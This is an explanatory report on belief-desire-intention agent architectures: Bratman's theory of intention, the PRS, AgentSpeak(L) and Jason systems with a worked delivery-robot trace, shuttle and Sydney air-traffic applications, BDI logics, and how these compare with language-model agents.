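# Belief-Desire-Intention Agents and Their Limits as a Foundation for Language-Model Agents

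## What BDI agents and language-model agents are

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a program that stores its beliefs, goals and intentions as separate data and uses them to choose its actions. Its beliefs are statements it currently treats as true, though some may be false. A desire is a state the program may try to bring about, and programmers usually call it a goal once the program has adopted it. An intention is a goal the program has committed to, together with the partly executed plan for reaching it. Philosophers, logicians and programmers developed this model from the 1980s on, and engineers tried using it to handle space shuttle faults and manage telephone networks and air traffic. A language-model agent does much of the same work using a large language model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model observations as text and carries out the actions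 it writes. The agent can run without anyone defining what a belief or an intention is.

### Deciding while the world moves

BDI addresses the problem that reasoning takes time. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued that the two traditions then concerned with rational choice, decision theory and AI planning, had largely neglected this problem. In decision theory, an agent chooses from a given set of alternatives the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This may suit an agent with unlimited computing power, but a real agent needs time to calculate, and the longer it takes, the more likely it is that the facts it started from have changed. AI planning programs did search for ways to reach a goal, but most of them assumed that the starting situation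 would not change during the search.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use air traffic control to illustrate a dilemma about when a program should replan. A program has worked out a landing sequence for the aircraft approaching an airport, and then the wind changes. Decision theory would have it compute the sequence again, but this takes up time for acting, and another change in the wind could make the new sequence outdated too. A conventional program would run its procedure to the end despite the change. Rao and Georgeff instead have the program store its chosen course of action, which they call an intention, and reconsider it only when something significant changes. They explicitly assume that the program can recognise a significant change instantly. If recognising one took as long as replanning, storing the intention would save no time.

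### Why a belief plus a desire is not yet an intention

The theory behind BDI agents comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman thought that people settle matters in advance all the time, and that some philosophers left this out when they reduced intentions to certain desires and beliefs.

An example in *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) shows how intending to do something differs from wanting to do it and believing you can. Someone wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows there isn't time for both. Having both desires is not irrational. The person also believes that going to the court will get them a game and that staying at the desk will get the paper done, but still has not decided what to do. A stronger desire for basketball would not settle the matter, because another consideration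 may outweigh it. Suppose the person then decides to play. They now need to work out how to get to the court, not whether to play, and they drop the plan of writing all afternoon without weighing it again. They may still want to finish the paper, but it would be a mistake in reasoning to keep *intending* to finish it today.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises the theory, intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration and serve as inputs to further reasoning about means. This role places three demands on an agent's intentions. They should be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. They should be means-end coherent, so that an agent that intends E, and believes that it must intend M to achieve E, also intends M. They should also be reasonably stable. Bratman defends these demands on pragmatic grounds, arguing that agents that respect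 them will get more of what they rationally want over the long run.

That defence has trouble with bad decisions. If an intention counts as a reason to act, then making a bad decision helps to justify acting on it. If it doesn't count, the theory seems to recommend following a habit of reasoning that works well on average, even in cases where it leads someone to act wrongly. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, conclude that there are no such special demands, only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. This objection is serious for a theory of human rationality but much milder for a software design, because a designer chooses a policy for its results over many runs and expects it to fail in some of them. Bratman later conjectured something similar, that a less restricted consequentialist standard might suit the design of a resource-bounded planner, though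 not reflective people.

Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into a design in their 1988 paper. In it, intentions do three jobs.

- They settle what to do. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting can base its other reasoning on the assumption that it will be there.
- They pose problems about means. Once the agent has decided to read a certain book today, it has to get hold of a copy, and one component proposes the library and the bookshop.
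- They screen out options. A compatibility filter rejects whatever clashes with existing plans, and only the survivors go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other.

When the surroundings change, a second component proposes options that no existing plan called for. An override lets certain options past the filter even though they are incompatible with existing plans, so that the agent can reconsider a plan when its information turns out to be wrong.

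The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggested simple tests, such as whether two activities overlap in time, and accepted that such tests would sometimes pass a bad option or block a good one. They also wanted plans to stay partial. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan to buy the book, since the agent could use a credit card. An agent that fills in every detail early will therefore reject options it could have kept.

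### From the Procedural Reasoning System to Jason

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), from the California research institute SRI International, was one of the first working systems of this kind. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes how PRS steered a mobile robot called Flakey along corridors and interrupted that task to handle a simulated jet failure on a space station. In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a logic for stating what such an agent believes, desires and intends. By 1995 PRS had a successor, dMARS, and d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues published *A Formal Specification of dMARS* in 1998. In 1996 Rao condensed the PRS style of programming into AgentSpeak(L), a small logic-based language. Jason is an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak(L), and Rafael Bordini, Jomi Hübner and Michael Wooldridge published its textbook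 in 2007.

These programs are less directly connected to Bratman's theory than the shared vocabulary suggests. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel paper by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, Martha Pollack, who had worked with Bratman on the 1988 design, pointed out that PRS leaves the programmer to specify how beliefs, desires and intentions affect one another. A programmer can follow Bratman's advice about screening options or ignore it, so a program may have the data structures of a BDI agent while its behaviour reflects very little of his theory.

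The BDI model reflects what programmers of the time had to work with. For one thing, people had to supply the knowledge. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand applied PRS to the space shuttle's small steering jets and tested it against a simulator. One copy of PRS held the malfunction procedures, nearly as they appeared in the shuttle manuals, and another handled sensors and valves. In one test, a pressure sensor sticks at 170 pounds per square inch while its twin correctly reads 245. The stuck sensor sets off an alarm, and the first copy requests the true pressure from the second. The second could average the two readings and return 207, which is wrong. Someone had to anticipate this problem and write the fix by hand. Georgeff and Ingrand marked the sensor check as a "safety handler" and wrote another procedure that runs safety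 handlers before anything else.

Computing time was scarce too. Planning from first principles required a search that could grow exponentially, so Georgeff and Lansky gave the robot a stock of ready-made procedures and let it choose among them. Such a stock is now called a plan library. Each entry is a plan rule, which specifies the event that triggers it, the context in which it applies, and a body of actions and subgoals. Rao and Georgeff ruled out using a general theorem prover to run an agent because nobody could bound the time it would take. The belief base in their practical version holds only plain facts about the present, with no "either-or" or "if-then" statements.

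People also had to be able to see what the program was doing. Georgeff and Ingrand wanted it to explain a proposed action in terms familiar to astronauts and mission controllers, and to display the procedures it was about to execute. Readable plans were easier to change, too. Rao and Georgeff reported that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change a pilot's tactics from two months to less than a day.

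### How a language-model agent works

A language-model agent is built around a model that has already learned a great deal from written text, including procedures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a language model plus a harness. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The harness is ordinary code that builds the model's input, processes its output, runs tools and keeps track of the state of the task.

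Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to move a meeting to Thursday. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured output naming a function and its inputs. Here, the call is to read Thursday's calendar. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The result shows that three o'clock is free, so the model writes a second tool call to move the meeting to that time. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it.

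The model retains nothing of the task between calls, so the harness must supply whatever matters each time. This must all fit in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can read at once. For longer tasks, the harness shortens the record or moves parts of it to external memory, such as files or a database, and retrieves what seems relevant. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of long-term store, including libraries of skills, records of past attempts and document collections that the agent can search.

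Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, an early and influential version of this loop, in 2022. A few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to alternate between a written thought, an action and the resulting observation. Agents still follow this pattern, but the prompt no longer has to teach it because developers now train models to use tools and carry out long tasks. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Tool calls follow fixed formats, and a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to outside services. Current harnesses also manage memory and reusable skills, and agents operate browsers, write and run code, and work with other agents.

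### What "formal foundation" means

The parts of this loop are easy to describe in BDI terms. The user's request looks like a goal, the calendar entry in the context window like a belief, and a to-do list that the model wrote ten steps ago like an intention. This likeness may not amount to a formal foundation. In this report, an agent has a formal foundation if it has defined mental states, defined rules for changing them, and properties that someone can prove from those states and rules. PRS has a modest property of this kind. Georgeff and Ingrand designed its interpreter to notice any new event within a bounded time, so a user who can also analyse the timing of the procedures that choose between tasks can prove that the application will respond in time.

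A language-model agent, as developers ordinarily build one, has no definition of an intention. Its context window may contain the sentence "next I will move the meeting", but nothing defines that sentence as an intention or specifies what would count as giving it up. Rules of change do exist at a lower level, since the harness is code and the model's arithmetic is exact. But no rule covers intentions, such as a rule that the agent drops the plan to move the meeting once it learns that the organiser has cancelled it. A good model will very probably drop the plan because of its training, but developers have to test whether it does. They can still prove some things about the harness. If every payment must pass through code that requires confirmation, a programmer can prove that no unconfirmed payment goes out, whatever the model writes.

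Rao and Georgeff offered verified behaviour for BDI agents only if the designer knows how the environment changes. They also conceded that the idealised agent described by their logic needs proof procedures that no computer can carry out. The systems they built were simplifications of that agent, so a theorem about the logic does not necessarily hold for the program. The panel paper by Georgeff and colleagues listed this among the open problems, noting that BDI lacked the well-understood model of computation that logic programming had. With AgentSpeak(L), Rao tried to close the gap by starting from a language simple enough to run, rather than from the logic, and giving exact rules for how it runs.

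## How a BDI program runs, step by step

A BDI program runs as a loop. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes how the loop usually works. The agent reads its sensors, and a belief revision function adds the new information to the belief base without letting it contradict existing beliefs. An option generator then proposes goals that suit the agent's beliefs and current intentions. A filter selects the realistic goals, which become intentions. The agent acts on them and starts again.

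In the loop that Rao and Georgeff published in 1995, the agent carries out at most one basic action per pass, so it never goes long without checking for new events. At the end of each pass, the agent drops goals that it has achieved or that have become impossible. Rao and Georgeff pointed out that this loop does not specify how an agent could generate options and choose among them fast enough to be useful. AgentSpeak(L) reduces both tasks to looking up plan rules.

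### The AgentSpeak(L) cycle

An AgentSpeak(L) program consists of some initial beliefs and a plan library. Jason also lets the programmer write initial goals. Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, the interpreter's manual, give this plan rule as an example:

```
+concert(A,V) : likes(A) <- !book_tickets(A,V).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, the part between the colon and the arrow is the context, and the rest is the body. Capital letters stand for variables. If the agent comes to believe that artist A is playing at venue V, and it also believes that it likes A, it adopts the goal of booking tickets. A plus sign means that a belief or goal has been added, and a minus sign means that one has been removed. An exclamation mark marks an achievement goal, which is something to bring about. A question mark marks a test goal, which looks something up in the belief base.

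Everything the program does begins with an event, which is a pair ⟨t, i⟩, where t is the change that occurred and i is the intention that produced it. If the change came from the sensors, i is empty and the event is external. If a running plan reached a subgoal, i is the intention containing that plan and the event is internal.

An intention is a stack of partly executed plans. The plan at the bottom serves the original goal, and each plan above it serves a subgoal that the plan below is waiting on. Ordinary programs use the same kind of stack to keep track of nested function calls. A BDI agent can have many of these stacks at once and works on them in small steps.

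One cycle goes as follows.

1. The agent updates its belief base from its sensors and adds an event for each belief that changed. Jason also reads incoming messages at this point.
2. The event selection function picks one event ⟨t, i⟩.
3. The interpreter collects the relevant plans, whose triggers match t once it has filled in the variables. If P is the plan library and θ is a way of filling in variables, the relevant plans are {pθ : p ∈ P and trigger(p)θ = tθ}.
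4. It keeps the applicable plans, whose contexts follow from the belief base B. In symbols, these are {pθσ : pθ is relevant and B ⊨ context(p)θσ}, where σ fills in any variables that are still open.
5. The plan selection function picks one applicable plan. For an external event, this plan starts a new intention. For an internal event, it goes on top of the stack i.
6. The intention selection function picks one intention, and the interpreter executes the next item in its top plan. If the item is an action, the agent performs it. If it is a test goal, the interpreter searches the belief base. If it is an achievement goal, the interpreter creates an internal event, and the intention waits for a later cycle to handle it.
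7. When a plan has nothing left to execute, the interpreter removes it from the stack, together with the subgoal it served.

The language leaves the three selection functions open, so designers can write their own. By default, Jason selects the oldest event, the first applicable plan in the program text, and each intention in turn. For more sophisticated selection, designers can annotate plans with information for a selection function to use. Boissier's (2023) lecture slides on Jason, *Multi-Agent Coordination*, show a plan annotated with a 0.3 chance of success and a usual payoff of 0.9.

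This cycle has no separate deliberation stage. A goal becomes an intention as soon as the interpreter picks a plan for it, and nothing compares the new intention with the old ones. The cycle lacks both the compatibility filter at the centre of Bratman and colleagues' 1988 design and the clean-up at the end of Rao and Georgeff's loop.

### A delivery robot and a closed door

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a parcel for a room that has a front door and a back door. It receives readings from sensors in the building that show which doors are open. Its program has one plan rule for delivering the parcel, two for reaching the room and one for recovering from failure. The letters on the left only label the rules.

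```
D   +!deliver     : holding(parcel) <- !reach(room); put_down(parcel).
F   +!reach(room) : open(front)     <- go_to(front); enter(front).
B   +!reach(room) : open(back)      <- go_to(back); enter(back).
R   -!reach(room) : true            <- !reach(room).
```

The table shows the robot's cycles under Jason's default selection functions. To keep the table short, we assume each action finishes in the cycle that starts it. The last three columns show the state at the end of each cycle.

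| Cycle | What happens | Belief base | Event queue | Intention stack, top plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Someone requests a delivery. | holding(parcel), open(front), open(back) | +!deliver | Empty |
| 1 | D starts a new intention and reaches its subgoal. | holding(parcel), open(front), open(back) | +!reach(room) | D: waiting to reach the room, then put_down(parcel) |
| 2 | F and B are both applicable, and F comes first in the program. The robot goes to the front door. | holding(parcel), open(front), open(back) | Empty | F: enter(front)<br>D: put_down(parcel) |
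| 3 | The front door closes. No rule has this event as its trigger, so the interpreter discards it. The robot tries to enter and fails. | holding(parcel), open(back) | -!reach(room) | F: failed<br>D: put_down(parcel) |
| 4 | R handles the failure by setting the goal again. | holding(parcel), open(back) | +!reach(room) | R: waiting to reach the room<br>F: failed<br>D: put_down(parcel) |
| 5 | Only B is applicable now. The robot goes to the back door. | holding(parcel), open(back) | Empty | B: enter(back)<br>R: nothing left<br>F: failed<br>D: put_down(parcel) |
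| 6 | The robot enters the room. B, R and F come off the stack. | holding(parcel), open(back) | Empty | D: put_down(parcel) |
| 7 | The robot puts the parcel down, and D comes off the stack. | holding(parcel), open(back) | Empty | Empty |

In cycle 3 the robot tries to go in even though it already has the information that the door is closed, because AgentSpeak(L) checks a plan's context only when it chooses the plan. After cycle 7 the belief base is wrong, because it still contains holding(parcel) until the robot reads its sensors at the start of cycle 8.

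The delivery rule D does not specify a door. The program chooses how to reach the room only when it has to, in cycle 2 and again in cycle 5, based on the robot's beliefs at that moment. The robot carries on after its first attempt fails because the goal of delivering the parcel stays at the bottom of the stack throughout. The stack also shows the reason for each action. In cycle 5, a reader starting from the top can see that the robot is going to the back door to reach the room, and that it needs to reach the room to deliver the parcel.

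Anyone who has the program and its selection functions can work out a table like this in advance for any sequence of doors opening and closing. A language-model agent has no such rules from which to predict its actions, though it might make the better choice in cycle 3 and turn round.

### When a plan fails

A plan fails when one of its actions fails, when a test goal finds no matching belief, or when one of its subgoals has no applicable plan. Rao's original AgentSpeak(L) allowed triggers such as -!reach(room), but he did not define what they meant.

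Jason fills this gap by looking for a recovery rule for the goal that the failed plan was meant to achieve. If there isn't one, the failure passes to the parent goal, then to that goal's parent, and so on down the stack. If none of these goals has a recovery rule, Jason discards the whole intention. Without rule R, the robot would stop at the closed front door, still holding the parcel and with nothing left to do. The programmer could prevent this by adding a recovery rule for the whole delivery, which might send the robot back to the mail room.

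Boissier gives an example with five goals, each calling the next. The fifth is written to fail, and only the third has a recovery rule, which prints a message. The failure passes from the fifth goal to the fourth and then to the third, where Jason prints the message. Jason then resumes the second goal's plan as if the third goal had succeeded, which could surprise a programmer. If R had an empty body, the robot would treat its failure to enter the room as dealt with, go on to the next step of D and put the parcel down outside the closed door.

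R also doesn't record what the robot has tried. If the front door were open but something invisible to the sensors blocked it, the robot would choose F every time. Boissier avoids this with a pattern in which each plan adds a belief that the agent has tried it, and the plan's context rules out a second attempt. Some other BDI languages, such as CAN, keep the untried applicable plans and move on to the next one automatically. If both doors stay closed, R makes the robot try forever, so the programmer needs a commitment strategy that specifies when to give up.

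Jason also labels each failure with its cause, and a recovery rule can use that label. One of Boissier's rules applies only when the agent has no relevant plan for a goal. The agent then asks another agent for a plan, adds the plan it receives to its plan library and tries the goal again.

In a language-model agent, a failed tool call usually adds an error message to the context window. The model may then retry the call, try another approach or abandon the larger task, whereas in Jason the recovery rules determine what happens next.

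### When intentions get in each other's way

Suppose the programmer now adds a rule to stop the robot running out of power:

```
+battery(low) : true <- go_to(charger); charge.
```

A low battery reading is an external event, so this rule starts a second intention, and by default Jason alternates between the two. If the warning comes while the robot is on its way to the front door, the next action may be go_to(charger). The robot leaves for the charger, then tries to enter the door as the next step of the delivery intention, but it is no longer at the door. This fails, so R sends the robot back to the door, where it may try to charge its battery as the next step of the other intention.

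Both plans work when they run alone. One advantage Rao and Georgeff listed for their approach is that programmers can add plans without modifying existing ones. The existing code can stay unchanged, but a new plan can still make an old one fail if both need the same wheels.

The bluntest remedy is to mark a plan as atomic, which makes Jason run it to the end without working on any other intention. If the delivery plan is atomic, no other intention can move the robot away from the door, even to charge its battery. The programmer therefore gives up quick reactions while the plan runs.

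Programmers can also use beliefs as locks. Bordini and Hübner describe a robot that collects garbage on Mars and takes it to a second robot at an incinerator. While the first robot searches, its belief base contains checking(slots), and its rules for moving to the next square and for dealing with new garbage both require this belief. When it finds garbage, it records its position and deletes the belief, so neither rule can interrupt the trip to the incinerator. It restores the belief after returning to the recorded position.

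Another common problem is that two events can start the same job. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) discusses an agent that invites bids for a task and awards a contract. It should award the contract when every bidder has answered or after four seconds, whichever comes first. Either event can start the award, so the agent could award the contract twice. To prevent this in standard Jason, the context of the award plan has to check that no other award is already in progress for the same task.

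PRS, the system behind the space shuttle work, gave programmers more control over this by letting them write metalevel plans, which are plans about the agent's own intentions. Georgeff and Ingrand show why the shuttle program needed them even for closing a single valve. A valve takes about two seconds to move. While it moves, its indicator doesn't match the switch and passes through a position that can also mean a fault. One movement of the switch therefore produces one intention to close the valve and two to investigate apparent faults. The investigations suspend themselves to give the valve time to finish moving. One of them waits until the switch and indicator match or ten seconds have passed, and warns the crew only if the indicator is still in the fault position. A metalevel plan decides which intention runs next. The safety-handler rule that stopped PRS from reporting a false average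 pressure was also a metalevel plan.

All of these remedies depend on a programmer noticing that two plans might collide.

### Reactions that belong to a goal

Bordini and colleagues think part of the trouble comes from rules like the one for the low battery, which start an intention without a goal. The programmer knows the aim is to keep the robot powered, but that aim isn't in the program, so the agent cannot reason about it. Such plans are also harder to reuse. For example, an agent that has another reason to make tea cannot use a tea-making plan triggered by thirst.

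Their alternative builds on AgentSpeak(ER), a language they proposed in 2018. They require every plan in the library to serve an explicit goal, and they put reactions inside those plans. Each plan has a goal, a context, a body, a goal condition that is true once the agent has achieved the goal, and any number of nested plans and reactive rules.

Each cycle now begins by checking the goal conditions, starting at the bottom of each stack, because once a lower goal is true the plans above it have no purpose. This check restores half of the clean-up in Rao and Georgeff's loop. When a belief changes, the interpreter searches every current intention for matching reactive rules. If it finds an applicable one, it places that rule's steps ahead of the intention's remaining steps, so the reaction runs before the rest of the plan it interrupts. The two can't alternate as separate intentions would.

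With this design, the delivery robot's front-door plan could include a rule that makes the plan fail as soon as the door closes. The robot would then stop trying the closed door, and the rule would have no effect while the robot was doing something else. The bidding agent also becomes simpler. Collecting bids is one subgoal and awarding the contract is the next, so the award happens once. The conflict over the battery remains even if the programmer writes "keep the battery charged" as a proper goal, because that goal and the delivery both need the robot's wheels.

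Bordini and colleagues added these features to Jason and to a related language called ASTRA. They tested the extended Jason on one agent inviting bids from eleven others, with a growing number of negotiations running at once. Running time grew in proportion to the number of negotiations, and the extended Jason was faster than ordinary Jason. ASTRA gave a similar result. One reason ordinary Jason is slower is that it starts considering its rules for bids while still sending invitations, when those rules cannot yet apply. Bordini and colleagues accept that the speed advantage may be specific to this task. They care more about making programs clearer, but their evidence that the features do this is a handful of examples, and they leave tests on more complex systems to future work.

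### The space shuttle and Sydney airport

The shuttle program was far larger than the delivery robot's. According to the encyclopedia article *Procedural reasoning system*, it had over 100 plans, over 25 metalevel plans and over 1,000 facts about the steering jets.

In one of Georgeff and Ingrand's tests, a pressure regulator fails and the pressure in a fuel tank rises above 300 pounds per square inch. The program confirms the alarm and works out which of the two regulators has failed. Its plan includes the subgoals of closing both regulators' valves, but one is already closed, so that subgoal needs no action. The program then has the astronaut open the working regulator's valve. The last step is to hand this valve over to the onboard computers, which would shut it again if the pressure were still above 300. The program therefore suspends the intention, works on other tasks, and completes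 the handover once the pressure has dropped.

Georgeff and Ingrand ran these tests on a simulator they had built. They considered the results very good, but wrote that several research problems had to be solved before the program would be reliable enough for real space operations. A NASA project, *Reaction control system/remote manipulator system automation*, set out to evaluate PRS on faults in the shuttle's robot arm and to assess the program's potential for the planned Space Station Freedom.

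OASIS, the air traffic system for Sydney, got closer to everyday use. It advised the Flow Director, the controller who puts arriving aircraft in order and gives them landing times. Sydney could land up to 60 aircraft an hour in good conditions, but some runway combinations cut this to 12. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes a design with one PRS agent for each aircraft and five more for shared tasks, such as computing the landing order and modelling the wind.

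In an example with three aircraft, one would land at 01:02, but the sequencing agent assigns it 01:03, so the aircraft's agent has to find a way to lose a minute. It rules out a holding pattern, which normally takes at least four minutes, and offers the Flow Director a choice between a path 7.5 nautical miles longer and a descent at 280 knots instead of 300. The Flow Director chooses the slower descent. The aircraft then passes a radio beacon a minute late, so its agent restores the speed to 300 knots and the aircraft still lands at 01:03. If no change of speed or path could have made up the time, the agent would have asked the sequencing agent for a later slot, and the aircraft behind would have needed one too. As in the robot's program, the system first tries another way to reach the same goal and passes the problem to a higher level only if that fails.

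By 1992 OASIS could handle simulated peak traffic of 65 arrivals over three and a half hours. Rao and Georgeff reported in 1995 that it ran up to 70 or 80 agents at a time and was in trials at Sydney with live radar data. A later description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, puts its capacity at more than a hundred aircraft agents. According to this account, the prototype completed operational tests at Sydney in April 1995, and its developers planned to release a commercial version in late 1997.

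These three accounts show that a large BDI program could keep up with a busy airport, but not how much it helped, because none of them compares delays at Sydney with and without OASIS. OASIS also combined the BDI cycle with a search algorithm, which found the landing order, and conventional numerical code, which estimated the landing times. Controllers at Frankfurt and at Orly, near Paris, were already using sequencing systems written as conventional programs. Ljungberg and Lucas note that the Frankfurt system stopped tracking aircraft once it had set the order, but the one at Orly monitored their progress. An airport could therefore get monitoring without BDI. The argument for BDI was that it made such a system easier to build and change, and the evidence for that came mostly from the people who built it.

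## The logics of belief, desire and intention, and what they prove

BDI logics define what it is for an agent to believe, want or intend something. Logicians then derive how any agent that fits the definitions must behave, whereas tracing the delivery robot's cycles shows only what one program does in one situation. The two most influential BDI logics differ on whether intention is basic. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) builds intention out of beliefs and goals, while *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats it as a basic attitude of its own, as Bratman did.

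### Possible worlds and branching time

Suppose the delivery robot knows that the front door is open but has no reading from the back door. A logician can describe its beliefs by listing the two worlds it cannot rule out, one with the back door open and one with it closed. The robot believes whatever is true in both worlds, so it believes that the front door is open and has no belief either way about the back door.

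Intentions concern the future, so each world must also include time. For Cohen and Levesque, a world is a single line of events, and an agent that is unsure what will happen has several lines among its possible worlds. Rao and Georgeff make each world a tree, with one past and many futures. The branches of a tree represent the choices open to the agent, while separate trees represent what it does not know. The robot has two trees, both with a branch through the front door but only one with a branch through the back door.

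In a tree, something is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it is true on every branch. If the robot can either deliver the parcel or stay at its charger forever, delivery is optional but not inevitable. Rao and Georgeff also label events as successes or failures, because a failed attempt changes the world too. For example, a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails has a different future from one who succeeds and from one who never tries.

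### Intention as a goal that lasts

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent selects some of the worlds it believes possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the selected worlds. A handbook chapter by Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), *BDI Logics*, gives a simplified version of the definitions that lead from there to intention:

```
AGOAL(p)  =  GOAL(◇p) ∧ BEL(¬p)
PGOAL(p)  =  AGOAL(p) ∧ [ AGOAL(p) U (BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p)) ]
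INTEND(p) =  PGOAL(p) ∧ BEL(◇∃a HAPPENS(a, p))
```

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". ◇p means that p is true now or later, □p means that p is true from now on, and U means "until". HAPPENS(a, p) means that the agent performs action a and p is true afterward.

An agent has an achievement goal p if it has chosen for p to come true and believes that p is not true yet. The goal is persistent if the agent will keep it until the agent believes that p has come true or never will. The agent intends p if it also believes that its own action will bring p about.

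Cohen and Levesque's original definitions are more complicated and treat intending an action separately from intending a state of affairs. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of performing that action immediately after believing it is about to do so. This rules out accidents, so a robot that rolls through a doorway while trying to turn round has not carried out an intention to enter.

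Their full definition of a persistent goal also lets the agent give up the goal for some further reason. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the dormitory wall. Another student then opens the door. Climbing is still possible and hasn't happened, but the first student no longer has any reason to do it.

Other logicians have adjusted the definitions. Herzig and Longin's *C&L intention revisited* (2004) refined the achievement goal. As Meyer and colleagues explain it, the agent's goal should be to come to *believe* p, because it can drop the goal only once it believes it has succeeded. Otherwise a general could have the goal of getting a message through while being certain of never finding out whether it arrived. Sadek and Bretier proposed that an agent who intends something must want to use every means it believes would work.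 Critics objected that during a train strike this might commit someone who intends to visit Paris to stealing a car.

### Singh's objections

Cohen and Levesque proved that if an agent has a persistent goal p, then p will eventually be true, provided that the agent is never wrong when it believes p and will not come to believe p impossible before dropping the goal. The proof assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever, so the agent must eventually drop p. It may do so only when it believes that p is true or never will be. The conditions exclude the second case, so the agent comes to believe p, and since it is never wrong about this, p is true.

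The computer scientist Munindar Singh tested the theorem with an implausible goal, that Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh could hold this goal persistently, never rule it out and never be mistaken about it. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither man does anything to get him there. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) presents this objection and two others, and revises the theory to answer them.

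The fault lies in the assumption that goals don't last forever. It guarantees that the goal will end, and the other conditions allow it to end only in success, even if the agent never tries. Creel drops the assumption and distinguishes two strengths of intention. An agent weakly intends p if it has the persistent goal of bringing p about by its own actions. It strongly intends p if it also has a plan that it believes will now work. Creel then assumes that an agent with a weak intention will eventually form a strong one unless it comes to believe p impossible. In the repaired theory, no agent reaches the summit without a plan. But the theory still assumes that the agent will eventually make one, and a designer would have to show that this is true of a real program.

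Singh next objects that an agent that has just performed an action cannot intend to perform it again, because a persistent goal p requires the agent to believe that p is not yet true. Creel answers that agents intend actions for their results. Someone felling a tree intends each blow to leave the trunk thinner than the last one did, so no two blows have the same goal.

The remaining objection is about a cafeteria worker who has one order for tea and another for coffee. The worker picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, since the choice may depend on which pot is ready. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the worker will serve neither drink intentionally, because serving a drink intentionally requires believing, before picking up the cup, that the whole sequence for that drink is about to happen. Creel's weak intentions solve this, since the worker can have a weak intention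 for each order and settle the details later.

This last objection matters most for BDI programs, because their plans are usually partial. The delivery robot commits to the delivery before it chooses a door. A definition of intention that excluded such commitments would exclude most of what BDI agents do, as well as Bratman's partial plans.

### Three sets of worlds

Rao and Georgeff give the agent three sets of possible worlds at each moment, one each for beliefs, goals and intentions. The agent believes whatever is true in all its belief worlds, and its goals and intentions are defined the same way from their own sets.

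Every belief world must have a matching goal world, which is the same tree with some branches possibly removed, and every goal world must have a matching intention world, derived from it in the same way. In the robot's case, one belief world has branches leading to the front door, the back door and the charger. The matching goal world keeps only the branches on which the parcel reaches the room, and the matching intention world might keep only the branch through the front door.

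Several axioms follow from or accompany this picture. If an agent intends that something be optional, it has that as a goal, and if it has that as a goal, it believes that the thing is optional. An agent that intends a basic action does it, though it may fail. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, because an agent may have good reason to wait. Every intention eventually ends, whether or not the agent succeeds.

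None of these axioms determines how long an intention lasts. For that, Rao and Georgeff add one of three commitment strategies:

```
Blind:          INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p) ]
Single-minded:  INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p)) ]
Open-minded:    INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p)) ]
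```

A blind agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent when it no longer has the goal. The table applies these definitions to the delivery robot.

| What happens | Blind robot | Single-minded robot | Open-minded robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It puts the parcel down in the room and believes the delivery complete. | May drop the intention | May drop the intention | May drop the intention |
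| The sender cancels the delivery while a door is still open. | Keeps the intention and the goal | Keeps the intention and the goal | Drops both if it gives up the goal |
| It reads a notice that builders have bricked up both doors. | Keeps the intention and cannot accept the news | Accepts the news and drops the intention | Accepts the news and drops the intention |

The blind robot's reaction to the notice follows from the links between the sets of worlds. An agent that intends to reach the room must have reaching it as a possible goal, and must therefore believe it can get there. If the robot has to keep the intention, it also has to keep the belief, regardless of the notice.

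The single-minded formula also lets the robot give up sooner than the usual summary, "keep trying until it is impossible", suggests. The robot drops its intention when it *lacks the belief* that it can reach the room, even if it is only unsure. Suppose the front door is closed and the robot has lost its reading from the back door. In one of its belief worlds there is no way in, so it no longer believes that it can get in and gives up. To give up in Cohen and Levesque's logic, it would have to believe that it will never get in.

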